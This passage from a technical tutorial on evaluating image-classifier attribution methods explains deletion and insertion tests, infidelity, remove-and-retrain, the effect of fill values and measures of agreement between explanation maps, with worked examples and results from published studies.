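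However, removing pixels in tiles again favors explainers that match the test. Occlusion with 8 by 8 pixel patches scored perfectly for the smallest sets because it had measured exactly those drops in the output. The explainer of Schulz and colleagues was best once the test removed more than about 2,000 pixels.

### Faithfulness correlation

*Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020) turns the same comparison into a single score. The tester chooses one set size, draws random sets $S$ of that size, replaces their features with reference values and computes

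$$r = \operatorname{corr}_S\Big(\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i,\; f(x)-f(x_{\setminus S})\Big)$$

The sets should all be the same size. Otherwise, larger sets would usually have both larger sums and larger drops, and even an explainer that gave every feature the same positive value would appear to predict the output. Danese and colleagues correlate ranks instead of values, so that a few extreme drops don't dominate the correlation.

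A high correlation doesn't show that the attributions have the right size. Doubling all four attributions for the boat leaves the correlation at 0.95, and so does adding 1 to each of them, which would raise the sky's attribution from 0 to 1. Correlation therefore suits explainers like RISE, whose scores have no natural zero, but it can't confirm a statement such as "the sky contributed nothing".

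### Infidelity

To penalise errors of size, Yeh and colleagues replaced the correlation with a squared error. Their measure, infidelity, also allows changes other than removal. If $I$ is a random change that the tester subtracts from the image,

$$\text{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^\top\phi - (f(x)-f(x-I))\big)^2\Big]$$

For each draw of $I$, the tester multiplies each pixel's change by its attribution and adds up the products to get the predicted drop. The tester then runs the classifier on the changed image to get the actual drop. The score is the average squared difference between the two over many draws, and lower is better.

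The formula treats $\phi_i$ as an effect per unit of pixel change. Contributions from Integrated Gradients or SHAP already include the size of the change, and it is easy to multiply by it again by mistake. If a pixel has brightness 0.8 and a contribution of 0.4 relative to black, painting it black should lower the output by 0.4, but the formula gives 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. For tests that replace features with the reference, the tester can instead add up the contributions of the removed features.

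In the boat example, the predictions for the four single removals are off by 0.10, 0.10, −0.05 and 0.00, so the infidelity is 0.0056. Doubling the attributions raises it to 0.113, although the deletion area and the correlation stay the same. Many explainers produce values on an arbitrary scale, so Gevaert and colleagues first multiply the attributions by the factor that minimises the error:

$$\beta = \frac{\mathbb{E}_I\big[I^\top\phi\,(f(x)-f(x-I))\big]}{\mathbb{E}_I\big[(I^\top\phi)^2\big]}$$

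For the boat, $\beta$ is 0.78 and the infidelity falls to 0.0021. With this factor, we can use infidelity to compare Grad-CAM with SHAP, but it no longer detects when every contribution is too large by the same proportion. It still penalises adding the same amount to every attribution.

Yeh and colleagues also work out which explanation minimises infidelity for a given kind of change. In general it is a least-squares fit, and several familiar explainers are special cases (for some of them, after multiplying by the pixel values):

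| Change to the image | Explanation with the lowest infidelity |
|---|---|
| Whole image to the reference image | any that satisfies completeness |
| One pixel by a tiny amount | gradient |
| One pixel to zero | occlusion of single pixels |
| Random sets to zero, with suitable probabilities | Shapley values |

The choice of $I$ therefore largely determines which explainer scores best. If a test removes one pixel at a time, a low infidelity for occlusion confirms only that the program works. For images, Yeh and colleagues recommend removing random squares, which also involves far fewer combinations than removing every possible set of pixels. A tester should choose the change before looking at any scores, and it should match the question being asked, such as what happens if an object-sized region disappears.

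Different tests can also rank the same two maps in opposite orders. Suppose a second explainer gives the hull 0.40, the sail 0.10, the water 0.15 and the sky 0.00, which are exactly the drops in probability from removing each region alone. On single removals its correlation is 1 and its infidelity is 0, both better than the first explainer's. But under its scores, the deletion test removes the water before the sail. If the probability without the hull and the water is 0.40, the deletion curve is 0.90, 0.50, 0.40, 0.15, 0.10. The area under this curve is 0.3875, which is worse than the first explainer's 0.3625.

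Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that such reversals can occur between infidelity and two simpler measures used for text. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the output when the top-ranked features are removed, and sufficiency is the drop when only those features remain. With the hull and sail as the top features, the first explainer has a comprehensiveness of 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 and a sufficiency of 0.9 − 0.75 = 0.15. These values correspond to one point on the deletion curve and one on the insertion curve. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the tests differ in which changes they include, what counts as a correct prediction and how the results are combined, and that these choices must be justified by the explanation's intended use.

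### Comparing with a random order

A correlation of zero has an obvious meaning, but a deletion area of 0.49 may be good for one classifier and poor for another, depending on how well each tolerates missing pixels. Repeating the test with the pixels in random order provides a reference. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, did so for classifiers that recognise defect patterns on semiconductor wafers. The images are maps of 64 by 64 pixels that mark working and defective chips. The group explained three networks with Grad-CAM and a small vision transformer, ViT-Tiny, with attention rollout, which multiplies the attention weights of successive layers to estimate how much each patch feeds into the prediction. They set pixels to zero in 20 steps and averaged the areas over 198 images per network:

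| Network and explainer | Deletion: explainer / random | Insertion: explainer / random |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 with attention modules, Grad-CAM | 0.486 / 0.498 | 0.531 / 0.492 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 / 0.508 | 0.501 / 0.494 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 / 0.475 | 0.448 / 0.453 |
| ViT-Tiny, attention rollout | 0.221 / 0.480 | 0.689 / 0.480 |

On deletion, Grad-CAM did about as well as a random order on the ResNet and slightly worse on the DenseNet. Its areas had a standard deviation of about 0.28 between images on both networks, which gives each average a 95% margin of roughly ±0.04, so both differences could be due to chance. Attention rollout did much better than the random order on both tests. Grad-CAM's maps for the ResNet showed nearly the same blob in the upper left corner for every wafer, whatever the defect, but without the random column a reader might have taken its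 0.486 as evidence that it partly works on that network.

A result no better than random could also mean that the network uses evidence from so much of the image that no deletion order works well. Jia and colleagues also tested the networks with RISE, which lowered the deletion area to 0.091 on the ResNet and 0.130 on the DenseNet. RISE has an advantage because it builds its maps by setting regions to zero, as the test does, but its result shows that a much better order than Grad-CAM's exists. The transformer's architecture doesn't explain attention rollout's success either, since Grad-CAM scored 0.492 on the same transformer. All these areas were measured by setting pixels to zero, and attention rollout lost its lead when the group blurred the pixels instead.

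Danese and colleagues added a second control, a map that simply highlights the centre of the image. These are their results for ImageNet photographs, with some of the 13 methods they compared. PartitionSHAP estimates a relative of Shapley values for a hierarchy of image regions:

| Map | ResNet-50: deletion / insertion | VGG16: deletion / insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.152 / 0.352 | 0.090 / 0.239 |
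| Centre | 0.194 / 0.576 | 0.169 / 0.507 |
| Occlusion | 0.192 / 0.655 | 0.107 / 0.615 |
| LIME | 0.134 / 0.718 | 0.111 / 0.635 |
| RISE | 0.130 / 0.736 | 0.115 / 0.675 |
| PartitionSHAP | 0.066 / 0.734 | 0.051 / 0.659 |

Nine of the 13 methods beat the random map on deletion with the ResNet-50, but only two did with the VGG16. All 13 beat it on insertion with both networks. The centre map, which does not use the classifier, was harder to beat on insertion and outscored two of the methods with the ResNet-50.

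LIME and RISE still have some use on VGG16, since both do well on insertion. A random map probably removes pixels scattered over the whole photograph, which damages every object in it, while these two methods remove connected regions. Shuffling the explainer's own superpixels or tiles is a fairer control, because it removes pieces of the same size and shape as the explainer does.

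## Why removal tests mislead and disagree

If a grey patch replaces the hull in a photograph of a boat, the image is unlike any the classifier was trained on, so the patch itself may lower the probability of "boat". This mismatch between training and test images is called distribution shift.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs classified 76.7% of the intact images correctly but only 0.5% of the altered ones. Networks of the same design trained on altered photographs classified 63.5% of altered images correctly. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore still contained most of the information needed, and the original network failed mainly because the images were unfamiliar.

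### The fill value

The size of the shift depends on what the tester puts in place of the removed pixels. Black often stands out and leaves hard edges. The average colour is less extreme but also leaves edges. Blurring avoids hard edges but preserves rough shapes and colours, so part of the evidence remains. Inpainting uses a generative model to fill the hole with plausible content. It gives the most natural images, but if water and a mast remain, the model may well paint a new hull between them. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, by Cai and colleagues, argues that inpainting costs the tester precise control over what the test removes. It adds that if the fill differs from the explainer's reference image, the test measures a different change from the one the attributions describe.

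Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, ran the deletion test on a breast MRI classifier with four ways of removing patches. The classifier, a vision transformer, distinguishes scans with no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one, and was right on 57% of the 116 test scans. After scaling the intensities to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, they used −10 as black and 10 as white, both outside the range of the test scans. A third fill was the lowest intensity in each scan. The fourth option, attention masking, needs no fill because it excludes the patches from the transformer's attention computation. These are the areas under the deletion curve for some of the methods (lower is better):

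| Map | Black | Lowest intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, the best and worst maps differed by only 0.012, and HiResCAM scored slightly worse than random. With attention masking, HiResCAM beat the random map by 0.095 and Grad-CAM beat it by 0.176. These scores are areas averaged over three classes, so a network that gave every scan the same probabilities would score about 1/3. The random map scored close to that with black patches (0.355), which suggests that a few black patches anywhere were enough to keep the network from telling scans apart.

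Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking of explainers depends strongly on the fill. Their evidence is weak at the top of the table, where Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout swap places but never differ by more than 0.01, well within the margins of error. There is stronger evidence that an extreme fill can hide differences between explainers. Attention masking needs no fill colour, but it works only on transformers, and a scan with missing patches may still be unfamiliar to the network.

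In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026), the fill changed the three explainers' scores on photographs but not their order. With ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, and a fill of zero, which usually stands for the average colour, RISE scored 0.267 and Integrated Gradients scored 0.191 (insertion area minus deletion area). With blur, they scored 0.198 and 0.160, so the gap halved.

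Other tests are less stable. In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023) scored nine explainers and three dummy maps (random numbers, an edge detector and a bright spot in the centre) on 2,000 ImageNet images. They replaced the removed pixels with black, white or one of two kinds of random fill, and compared the resulting rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. τ between some fills was below 0.2 when the test removed single pixels, but stayed above 0.85 when it removed patches of 14 by 14 pixels. None of the faithfulness metrics consistently ranked all three dummy maps low across the networks and datasets.

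### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues tried to eliminate the shift by training the network again on altered images. Their test, remove-and-retrain (ROAR), has four steps:

1. Train a classifier and compute attributions for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-scoring pixels of each image with the average value of each colour channel. Make separate copies of the dataset with 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels replaced.
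3. Train five new networks of the same design from scratch on each altered training set.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images. The lower the accuracy, the better the explainer.

The new networks were trained on images containing the fill, so it should no longer disrupt them. But the test requires a lot of computation. Testing 18 explainers and variants at five removal levels, with five runs each, means training 450 networks per dataset.

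On ImageNet and on sets of bird and food photographs, gradient saliency, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation (a relative of gradient saliency) all did worse than a random order at every removal level. Removing their top pixels left more usable information than removing the same number at random. All three had appeared to work in tests without retraining. SmoothGrad also did worse than random, but VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, did far better.

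### Negative attributions survive removal

Cai and colleagues trace much of this result to the sign of the attributions. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest attributions first, so pixels with strongly negative attributions remain. These can be part of the object, like the wings in the earlier example. ROAR then removes the rest of the animal and leaves the wings, and the new network can learn to recognise the species from them. They prove that, under mild conditions, such secondary evidence becomes more useful for predicting the class once the stronger evidence is removed.

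The original ROAR results partly support this explanation. When Hooker and colleagues squared the attributions, which ranks pixels by size regardless of sign, the three basic explainers went from worse than random to slightly better. VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared also discard the sign, but squaring alone brought only a small gain, so discarding the sign can't explain their whole advantage.

Cai and colleagues propose several alternatives:

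| Test | Pixels removed first | What the tester trains | Good result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROAR | highest attributions | whole network from scratch | low accuracy |
| ROAR by absolute value | largest attributions of either sign | whole network from scratch | low accuracy |
| Keep and retrain | lowest attributions | whole network from scratch | high accuracy |
| Keep and fine-tune | lowest attributions | whole network, starting from its original weights | high accuracy |
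| Keep and fine-tune the last layer | lowest attributions | classification layer only | high accuracy |
| Remove and fine-tune the last layer | largest attributions of either sign | classification layer only | low accuracy |

Fine-tuning the last layer on a tenth of the training images for a tenth of the training passes is about 100 times faster than full retraining. The fine-tuned network also stays closer to the one under study, because the layers that extract image features don't change.

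With 90% of the pixels removed, gradient saliency, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients again did worse than random in ROAR. In the versions that keep the top pixels, Integrated Gradients came first on all three small datasets. The group then combined the two last-layer tests by measuring the area between their accuracy curves. A larger area is better:

| Dataset and network | Gradient saliency | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
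|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional network | 26.0 | 39.5 | 72.5 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | −1.4 | 5.2 | 20.0 |
| STL10, EfficientNet-B0 | −0.4 | 0.9 | 21.7 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 2.8 | 9.6 | 21.5 |
| ImageNet, Swin transformer | −5.0 | 14.4 | 3.3 |

Cai and colleagues consider the new tests more reliable partly because the tests favour Integrated Gradients, as theory predicts. This is somewhat circular, since the tests are meant to check whether the theory holds in practice. Integrated Gradients also had an advantage because the fill matched its reference image. Models with known correct attributions, such as those in the AttributionLab benchmark, allow a more independent check. Hooker and colleagues had already tried keeping the top pixels, but found that this barely separated the explainers.

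On the Swin transformer, Integrated Gradients did little better than random, possibly because of cancellation. For $f = (x_1 - x_2)^2$, with the reference (0, 0) and the input (1, 1), the output is zero along the straight path between them, so both features receive an attribution of 0. Yet resetting either one to 0 would change the output to 1. A version of Integrated Gradients that adds noise to the points on the path scored 30.1 on the same transformer.

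### Information in the data and use by the model

Retraining replaces the network that the explainer was supposed to explain. For the classifier that recognised boats by the water, a faithful map highlights the water, so ROAR would remove it. The new network could then learn to recognise boats by their hulls instead, and if its accuracy hardly fell, the faithful explainer would get a poor score. *GANMEX (2020)* describes ROAR as more of an indicator of how well an explainer finds the key features of the dataset. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluated network isn't the original one, and that accuracy may not fall until every copy of redundant evidence is removed.

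Their own artificial dataset illustrates the difference. Each example has 16 features,

$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10} + \mathbf{d}\eta + \frac{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}}{10}$$

and the label depends on whether $z$ is positive. Only the first four entries of $\mathbf{a}$ are non-zero, so only four features contain the signal. All 16 share the much stronger noise $\eta$, and $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ adds a little independent noise to each. The paper treats a ranking that puts the 12 features without signal first as the worst possible. Removing features in this order quickly lowered the accuracy of the original linear model. Retrained models lost no accuracy until all 12 had gone and the test began to remove the other four.

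The paper presents this as evidence that retraining is necessary. But a least-squares model also gives weight to the 12 features, because it can use them to cancel the shared noise. The original model depended on them, so its loss of accuracy was not merely an artefact. A retrained model can cancel the noise using the four remaining features.

ROAR scores can also improve for reasons unrelated to any network. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed either random single pixels or one random rectangle of the same total area from photographs of 200 bird species. The retrained networks reached these accuracies:

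| Area removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 75.6% | 72.7% | 71.0% | 67.7% | 62.0% |
| One random rectangle | 65.9% | 43.8% | 28.2% | 17.1% | 5.3% |

The rectangle is a far better explanation by ROAR's standard, though neither choice uses the classifier. Blurring attribution maps before removing pixels makes the removed areas more compact. Across three datasets, blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81. ROAD is a related test that fills removed pixels with a noisy average of their neighbours. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the network.

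Song and colleagues also construct an extreme case in which images have two pixels, each randomly black or white, and the first pixel determines the label. Depending on the model, the original map highlights either the first pixel or the second. If the tester replaces every map with one that highlights the first pixel, accuracy after retraining always falls to chance. The ROAR score improves even though the maps no longer depend on the model.

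*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information (2021)* reports a similar effect on CIFAR-10, where smoothing its own maps made their ROAR results match Grad-CAM's. Hooker and colleagues observed that VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared removed whole objects, so compact shapes may also explain part of these methods' success.

### Optimising the test score

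In October 2026, Møller and colleagues presented Ra-NEM, another explainer trained to produce maps with good deletion and insertion areas. Ra-NEM attaches a small map-making network to a frozen classifier. For each training image, it picks a random number $k$, keeps the $k$ top-ranked pixels and replaces the rest with zeros, blur or noise. Training adjusts the map-making network to raise the probability of the predicted class. The insertion area is this probability averaged over all values of $k$.

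One comparison of explainers used 1,000 ImageNet images and four classifiers. Ra-NEM's insertion area minus its deletion area averaged 0.494, against 0.422 for RISE and 0.374 for Integrated Gradients. Ra-NEM came first on three classifiers but fifth on VGG16, where it scored 0.139 below RISE. It took about 0.004 seconds per map, compared with 12.8 for RISE.

A high score means that the top-ranked pixels strongly affect the classifier's probability when removed pixels are replaced with the chosen fills. This helps someone find a small set of pixels that supports the prediction. The score doesn't show how much each pixel contributed, and Møller and colleagues say that Ra-NEM's values only rank the pixels. The map-making network could also have learned which holes disrupt the classifier most, although training with three fills makes this less likely.

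Some of their other checks are closer to independent evidence. Ra-NEM's maps changed when the researchers randomised the classifier's weights, and they were the most stable under small changes to the image. On the ResNet-50, changing the prediction required removing 17% of the image with Ra-NEM, against 24% with RISE. However, this test also fills the removed areas with zeros, so it resembles the training objective.

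Even with perfect optimisation, a single ranking may not be best for every value of $k$. Suppose region A alone gives a probability of 0.5, while B or C alone gives 0.2. B and C together give 0.9, but A with either gives only 0.6. The best single region is A, but the best pair is B and C, so no ranking is best at both sizes.

### How far metrics disagree: LATEC

In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) compared 17 explainers using 20 metrics in a benchmark called LATEC. Eleven metrics measure faithfulness, six measure how stable the explainers' maps are, and three measure how concise the maps are. For images, the benchmark uses ImageNet photographs, retina scans and aerial pictures, and applies the explainers to two convolutional networks and a vision transformer. It also covers 3D volumes and point clouds.

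These are some of the faithfulness ranks for images, where 1 is best and 17 is worst:

| Explainer | Insertion | Deletion | ROAD | Infidelity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 12 | 15 | 8 | 14 | 10 |
| LIME | 17 | 17 | 10 | 16 | 9 |
| Integrated Gradients | 5 | 14 | 12 | 8 | 13 |
| DeepSHAP | 2 | 3 | 9 | 12 | 2 |
| LRP | 14 | 11 | 16 | 15 | 1 |
| LRP combined with attention | 4 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 17 |

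The last method runs only on the transformer. LRP comes first on sufficiency but 11th or lower on all ten other faithfulness metrics. This is partly because sufficiency here measures whether images with similar maps receive the same prediction, unlike the measure of the same name described earlier.

Klein and colleagues tested whether each explainer's ranks varied less between metrics for the same property than random ranks would. They did in a large majority of cases for Expected Gradients, DeepSHAP and Kernel SHAP, but in only about 27% of cases for Occlusion, DeepLIFT and two other methods. Consistent ranks don't imply that an explainer is good, however, since most of the faithfulness metrics for images ranked Kernel SHAP among the worst.

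To rank explainers despite the disagreement, they take the median score over the images for each dataset and network, average these medians, and rank the explainers separately on each metric. They then report the mean and spread of each explainer's ranks. This avoids averaging raw scores, which have different scales and can contain extreme values. They recommend Expected Gradients as a first choice because it did consistently well on faithfulness and stability, although its image maps ranked last on conciseness. DeepSHAP had a better mean rank for faithfulness on images, at 4.8 against more than 5 for Expected Gradients.

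A mean rank still depends on which metrics it includes. Several of LATEC's faithfulness metrics remove the top-ranked parts of the image and measure the loss, so removal tests influence the mean rank more than infidelity, which appears once.

### Different criteria, different quantities

In November 2026, Shanklin and colleagues argued that faithfulness criteria disagree mainly because they define different quantities. They write the three choices behind each test in a common form:

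$$\text{faithfulness} = \mathcal{A}_{\omega\sim\nu}\big[\ell(\omega)\big]$$

Here $\nu$ selects the altered inputs, $\ell$ grades the model's response to each one, and $\mathcal{A}$ combines the grades. The form covers tests of a fixed model, so it excludes ROAR. Four of the tests described earlier fit it as follows:

| Test | Altered inputs | What counts in the explanation's favour | Combination |
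|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | random changes | a small error in the predicted drop | average |
| Faithfulness correlation | random sets of one size removed | larger drops for sets with larger attributions | correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | top features removed | a large drop | single value |
| Insertion | top features restored, at several sizes | a high output | average |

Their proof that such tests can reverse each other's rankings uses an example with four features. The model's output is 20 with all four present, and removing one at a time lowers it by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Three maps give the features these attributions:

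| Map | Attributions | Infidelity (lower is better) | Loss when only the top two remain (lower is better) | Loss when the top two go (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2 | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each map scores better on one test. The example involves no sampling error or retraining, so more careful measurement would not resolve the conflict. Shanklin and colleagues attribute it to the explanations, whose intended meaning is not specified. An attribution map can serve as a prediction of how the output will change, a ranking of features, or a way to select a few important ones. Shanklin and colleagues leave open whether some choices, such as the fill, are part of the definition of faithfulness or only of its measurement.

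Averaging several tests is useful when they measure the same quantity with different errors, because the errors can cancel. If the tests measure different quantities, the average depends on how many tests of each kind the evaluator includes. In the example, the mean ranks of the three maps are 2.33, 1.67 and 2.00, so map 2 ranks first. Adding two more tests that rank the maps like the last column changes the means to 2.6, 1.8 and 1.6, so map 3 ranks first. Averaging over images or random draws within one test doesn't have this problem.

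Shanklin and colleagues use the example of a US lender that must give its main reasons for refusing a loan to show how the intended use can help decide between tests. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit add 4 to the applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. Shapley values split the 4 equally, giving 2 to each factor, so a notice with two reasons names the late payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either named factor. The notice should arguably mention credit history and credit use if it is meant to help applicants find consequential errors, but it can reasonably leave them out if it is meant to divide responsibility for the score.

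## Measuring agreement with established explainers

A tester can also compare a new explainer's maps with those of LIME, SHAP or Grad-CAM for the same images. The comparison requires no retraining and, once the maps exist, no further runs of the classifier. However, agreement may not be evidence that a map is good, and the same two maps can look similar or different depending on how the tester measures agreement.

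In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) asked 25 data scientists what they count as disagreement between explanations. Of these, 21 named a difference in the top features, 19 a difference in the signs of those features, and 18 a difference in their order. All but one said the values themselves aren't comparable between explainers, because LIME returns the coefficients of a linear model and SHAP returns shares of the output. Most measures of agreement therefore use only the order, the signs or the top features.

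### Making two maps comparable

Before computing any measure, the tester should remove the differences that have nothing to do with how the explainers assign credit:

1. Explain the same class and the same output with both explainers.
2. Use the same reference image or fill value, for example the same grey in LIME and SHAP.
3. Convert both maps to the same features.
4. Treat negative values the same way in both maps.
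5. Apply the same normalisation, if the measure needs one.

A superpixel's score depends on whether the software removes minus signs or negative values before or after summing the pixel contributions. Suppose a superpixel has 100 pixels with contributions of 0.01 and 100 with −0.01. The contributions sum to 0, but the total is 1 if the software first sets negative values to zero, and 2 if it first takes absolute values. Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero in each cell of its grid, so a fair comparison with Integrated Gradients would first sum the signed pixel contributions in each cell, then set negative totals to zero.

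Normalisation can also change which value represents zero contribution. Dividing a map by its largest absolute value preserves the signs, but rescaling it to run from 0 to 1 does not. If the original values run from −0.10 to 0.40, a contribution of zero becomes 0.20, and if they run from −0.12 to 0.34, it becomes 0.26. A threshold of 0.25 would then exclude pixels with zero contribution in the first map but include them in the second.

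### A protocol and a reporting checklist

If two maps still differ after these steps, Sarpong and Commey propose a protocol for finding out why:

1. Check that both explainers use the same output and the same features.
2. Compare their reference images and their value functions. A value function defines the output when some features are absent. It may fill in absent pixels without regard to the visible ones, or with content that is likely given the visible ones.
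3. Estimate each explainer's approximation error by comparing its result with one that uses many more samples or steps.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if these checks don't account for the difference.

They argue that a disagreement between explainers is evidence about the model only to the extent that the explainers share these choices, along with any path and any distribution of altered images. Gradient saliency and KernelSHAP compute different quantities, so agreement between them would be surprising. Many common comparisons can't meet this strict protocol. Grad-CAM, for example, has no reference image to match with SHAP's, so a tester can only report that difference alongside the score.

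Their reporting checklist has ten items, which they illustrate with Integrated Gradients on an image classifier:

| Item | What to report | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Model and output | ResNet-50, logit of the predicted class |
| R2 | Features, and any processing of the map | single pixels |
| R3 | Reference image | blurred copy of the input |
| R4 | Rule for absent features | values from the reference image |
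| R5 | Path or sampling scheme | straight line, 200 steps |
| R6 | Axioms satisfied | completeness, linearity and others |
| R7 | Approximation error, sample sizes and random seeds | error below 1% compared with 2,000 steps |
| R8 | Effect of randomising the weights or training labels | map changes with random weights |
| R9 | A measure of faithfulness and one of stability | insertion area 0.74, maximum sensitivity 0.18 |
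| R10 | Failure modes that may apply | saturated gradients, unfamiliar images on the path |

R2 is especially important for measuring agreement because it covers signs, normalisation, clipping, smoothing and thresholds. The checklist describes one attribution at a time, so researchers comparing attributions also need to state the agreement measure and its settings.

### The measures

Spearman correlation compares the complete rankings. If $d_i$ is the difference between feature $i$'s ranks in the two maps and there are $n$ features without ties,

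$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when two explainers rank the features in the same order and −1 when the orders are opposite. Grad-CAM maps have many features tied at zero, so for these maps the tester gives tied features their average rank and computes the Pearson correlation of the ranks.

Krishna and colleagues define four measures for the top $k$ features. Let $T_k(A)$ be the $k$ features with the largest absolute attributions in map $A$. Feature agreement is the share of them that both maps have in common:

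$$\frac{|T_k(A)\cap T_k(B)|}{k}$$

Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists. Sign agreement counts it only if it has the same sign in both, and signed rank agreement requires the same position and sign. Pairwise rank agreement is the fraction of all pairs of features that the two maps put in the same order.

Structural similarity, a measure from image processing, compares small windows of the two maps:

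$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_A\mu_B+c_1)(2\sigma_{AB}+c_2)}{(\mu_A^2+\mu_B^2+c_1)(\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+c_2)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean in the window, $\sigma^2$ the variance and $\sigma_{AB}$ the covariance. The small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by zero, and the score is the average over all windows. A window in which both maps are zero scores 1, the maximum, so two sparse maps can score highly without highlighting any of the same pixels.

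The last common measure is the overlap of thresholded maps. The tester keeps the pixels above a threshold in each map and computes the intersection over union of the resulting masks $M_A$ and $M_B$, $|M_A\cap M_B|/|M_A\cup M_B|$. *Explainability in AI-Based Applications* (Grobrügge, Mishra and colleagues, 2024) adds a coverage ratio, $|M_A\cap M_B|/|M_A|$, for masks of different sizes. If $M_A$ covers a tenth of the image and lies inside $M_B$, which covers half, the intersection over union is only 0.2, but the coverage ratio is 1.

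| Measure | What it ignores | Average for unrelated random maps |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | size of the attributions, layout of the image | 0 |
| Feature agreement | order, sign, everything outside the top $k$ | $k/n$ |
| Rank agreement | sign, near misses in rank, everything outside the top $k$ | $1/n$ |
| Sign agreement | order, everything outside the top $k$ | $k/2n$ if both signs are equally likely |
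| Pairwise rank agreement | size of the attributions, layout | ½ |
| Structural similarity | how near a displaced region is, once it lies outside the window | depends on smoothness and scaling |
| Overlap | all differences within the masks and below the threshold | about $q/(2-q)$ if each mask covers a share $q$ |

### An example with five superpixels

Suppose two explainers score five superpixels of equal area. Both sets of attributions sum to 0.75, so a completeness check can't distinguish them.

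| Superpixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.05 | −0.10 |
| Map B | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.13 | −0.12 |
| Rank by signed value, A / B | 1 / 2 | 2 / 1 | 3 / 4 | 4 / 3 | 5 / 5 |
| Rank by absolute value, A / B | 1 / 2 | 2 / 1 | 3 / 5 | 5 / 3 | 4 / 4 |

With signed values, the squared rank differences sum to 4, so the Spearman correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Taking the absolute values of the same scores raises the sum to 10 and lowers the correlation to 0.5.

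The two maps have the same top two superpixels in opposite order. Feature agreement for $k = 2$ is therefore 1 and rank agreement is 0. Sign agreement is also 1. For $k = 3$, map A includes superpixel 3 and map B includes superpixel 4, so feature agreement drops to 2/3. For $k = 5$, feature agreement must be 1 because both lists contain all five superpixels.

Overlap depends just as much on the threshold. At a threshold of 50% of each map's maximum, both masks contain only superpixels 1 and 2, so the overlap is 1. At 30%, A's mask also includes superpixel 3 and B's includes superpixel 4, so the overlap falls to 2/4. At 20%, B's mask includes superpixel 3 as well, and the overlap rises to 3/4.

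A Spearman correlation of 0.8 is also weak evidence when there are only five features. Of the 120 possible orders, 8 give a correlation of at least 0.8, so two random rankings would agree this well about once in 15 tries. The correlation would still be 0.8 if map A gave the first superpixel 4.0 instead of 0.40, although that superpixel would then dominate the explanation.

### High agreement on segments, almost none on pixels

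Krishna and colleagues applied their measures to 1,449 PASCAL VOC photographs and a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. LIME and KernelSHAP scored the segments that people had outlined in each photograph, using 100 altered copies per image. The two explainers agreed closely on every measure:

| Measure | LIME and KernelSHAP |
|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | 0.90 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | 0.93 |
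| Feature agreement | 0.95 |
| Rank agreement | 0.85 |
| Sign agreement | 0.92 |
| Signed rank agreement | 0.82 |

The gradient-based explainers scored individual pixels. The Spearman correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001, and the other gradient-based pairs also disagreed strongly.

The two comparisons differ in the number of features, and Krishna and colleagues suggest that this matters. A PASCAL photograph usually has only a few outlined segments. With three segments, two random orders are identical one time in six. They also don't report $k$ for the images, and feature agreement approaches 1 as $k$ approaches the number of segments.

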